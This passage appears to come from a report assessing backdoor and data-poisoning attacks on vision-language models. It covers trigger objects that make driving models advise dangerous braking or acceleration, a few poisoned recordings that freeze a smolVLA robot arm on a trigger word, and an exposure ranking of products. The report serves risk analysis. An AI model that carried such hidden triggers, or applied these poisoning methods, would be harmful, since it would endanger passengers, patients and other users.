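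The researchers took 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They used an image editor to add the object to each one and a language model to rewrite the recommended action. They trained LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on both the edited and unedited versions, then tested the models on edited versions of 1,000 other pictures. The table shows how often each model recommended the dangerous action.

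| Object | LLaVA, brake | LLaVA, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% |

Without the object, the models recommended the dangerous action for at most 3.7% of pictures. Some figures need a little caution, because the paper gives both 89.5% and 83.3% for LLaVA with balloons as the object and acceleration as the action. Scores on general questions about images hardly changed.

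The tests on real photographs are more convincing, because edited pictures may contain traces that a model learns to recognise. Ni and colleagues took some of the photographs themselves and collected others online. In 100 photos of people holding balloons, LLaVA recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The attack failed more often in crowded scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

This is good evidence that an everyday object can trigger dangerous advice, but not that a car would have hit anyone. The researchers tested only written answers to photographs, with no moving vehicle or software to carry out the advice. A real car might have a separate braking system that overrides a command to accelerate towards a pedestrian. Yuan and colleagues had a similar result, also with still images. A model with their backdoor called the light green in all 50 test pictures that showed both a red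 light and the trigger, a speed-limit sign.

In tests of BadVLMDriver, the football trigger rarely worked after the researchers tuned the backdoored LLaVA on 3,000 clean driving pictures. They point out that this takes about as much effort as tuning a clean model, so it offers little to a company that bought a model to avoid that work. The company would also need to suspect a problem, since it wouldn't know which object to test.

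We have not checked which cars on sale use a VLM to help make driving decisions, or who supplies the models. A passenger in such a car would probably never read the model's answer and would notice only the sudden braking or acceleration it caused, perhaps too late to react.

### Robots that learn from shared recordings

Robot training is much more open to outside contributors. LeRobot, an open-source software library for robots, supports cheap hardware and a shared collection of recordings from homes and laboratories. According to figures that Bühler and Schutera cite, the collection held 481 datasets with about 22,900 recordings. Developers use such community data to train base models, which others then adapt.

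In July 2026, Bühler and Schutera tested one of those models, smolVLA, on a real robot arm. smolVLA is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements instead of text. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. The researchers recorded the task 400 times, using 320 recordings for training and 80 for testing. They added zero, one or three poisoned recordings to the training set, in which a nonsense trigger word preceded the instruction and the arm held a fixed position.

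Each of the three models made 120 attempts, 30 without the trigger word and 90 with it. The table shows how often the arm completed the task, so a low figure means the attack worked.

| Poisoned recordings | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0.0% |

With three poisoned recordings, just under 1% of the total, the arm went to the fixed position and never completed the task. With one poisoned recording, it still moved roughly the right way but usually failed. The word also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although it had always come first in the training data.

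The first row shows that the strange word lowered even the clean model's success rate, from about 50% to 27.8%. The poison therefore accounts for the fall from 27.8% (about 25 successes in 90 attempts) to zero. That is still a large effect, and the frozen position is hard to explain by the word's strangeness alone.

At the same 1% share, an attacker would need about 230 recordings to poison the whole LeRobot collection. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned recordings rather than their share, a handful might be enough. Bühler and Schutera leave that question open, and they tested only one robot, one task and one trigger word. Anyone who replayed their poisoned recordings would easily spot them, since each repeats a single frame for 15 seconds. An attacker could presumably disguise the recordings better, but Bühler and Schutera didn't test that.

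The arm's owner would see immediately that it had stopped, but might blame the hardware, especially since even the unpoisoned model failed half the time. Stopping is harmless when the arm is moving Lego, but it might be dangerous if a robot were holding something hot or heavy. The trigger word was deliberately odd so that nobody would say it by accident, and an attacker would need some way to get it into the robot's instructions.

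### Exposure ranked by the strength of the evidence

The table below ranks product types by how directly the experiments apply to them, not by how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. The search found no confirmed case of a poisoned VLM for any row. "Unknown" means the available evidence doesn't reveal the training data, and "unchecked" marks a point that the developers' own documents might settle.

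| Type of product | Who could add poison | Laboratory evidence | What remains open | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Products built on open-weight VLMs | Web publishers, contractors, anyone who uploads altered weights | Strong: many attacks on the same downloadable models | How far each product's own training changes the result | Inserted text and refusals, yes; false labels, often not |
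| 2. Assistants that search company pictures | Anyone whose pictures enter the database | Fairly strong: Vis-Poison fooled clean commercial models | Whether named products search pictures this way (unchecked) | Rarely, because the stored picture supports the false answer |
| 3. Robots trained on shared recordings | Contributors to public datasets | Moderate: Bühler and Schutera used a real arm, but only one task | Whether a few recordings are enough in a large collection | Yes, though the cause would be unclear |
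| 4. Medical image assistants | People who label data, add database entries or supply the model | Moderate: Yang and colleagues made reports less accurate, and Yuan and colleagues added false drug advice | Origin and data of products in clinical use (unchecked) | A doctor might; a patient probably wouldn't |
| 5. Cars that take advice from a VLM | The supplier of the model | Limited: Ni and colleagues tested photographs, not a car | Which cars on sale use a VLM this way (unchecked) | Only when the car acted |
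| 6. Image descriptions for blind people and alt text | Depends on the model behind the product (unchecked) | Indirect: false traffic lights and altered captions in open models | Model and training data (unchecked) | Usually not |
| 7. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Possibly web publishers and data contractors | Indirect: experiments on CLIP, text models and small open VLMs | Image data, filters and preference data (unknown) | Only someone who knew the subject |
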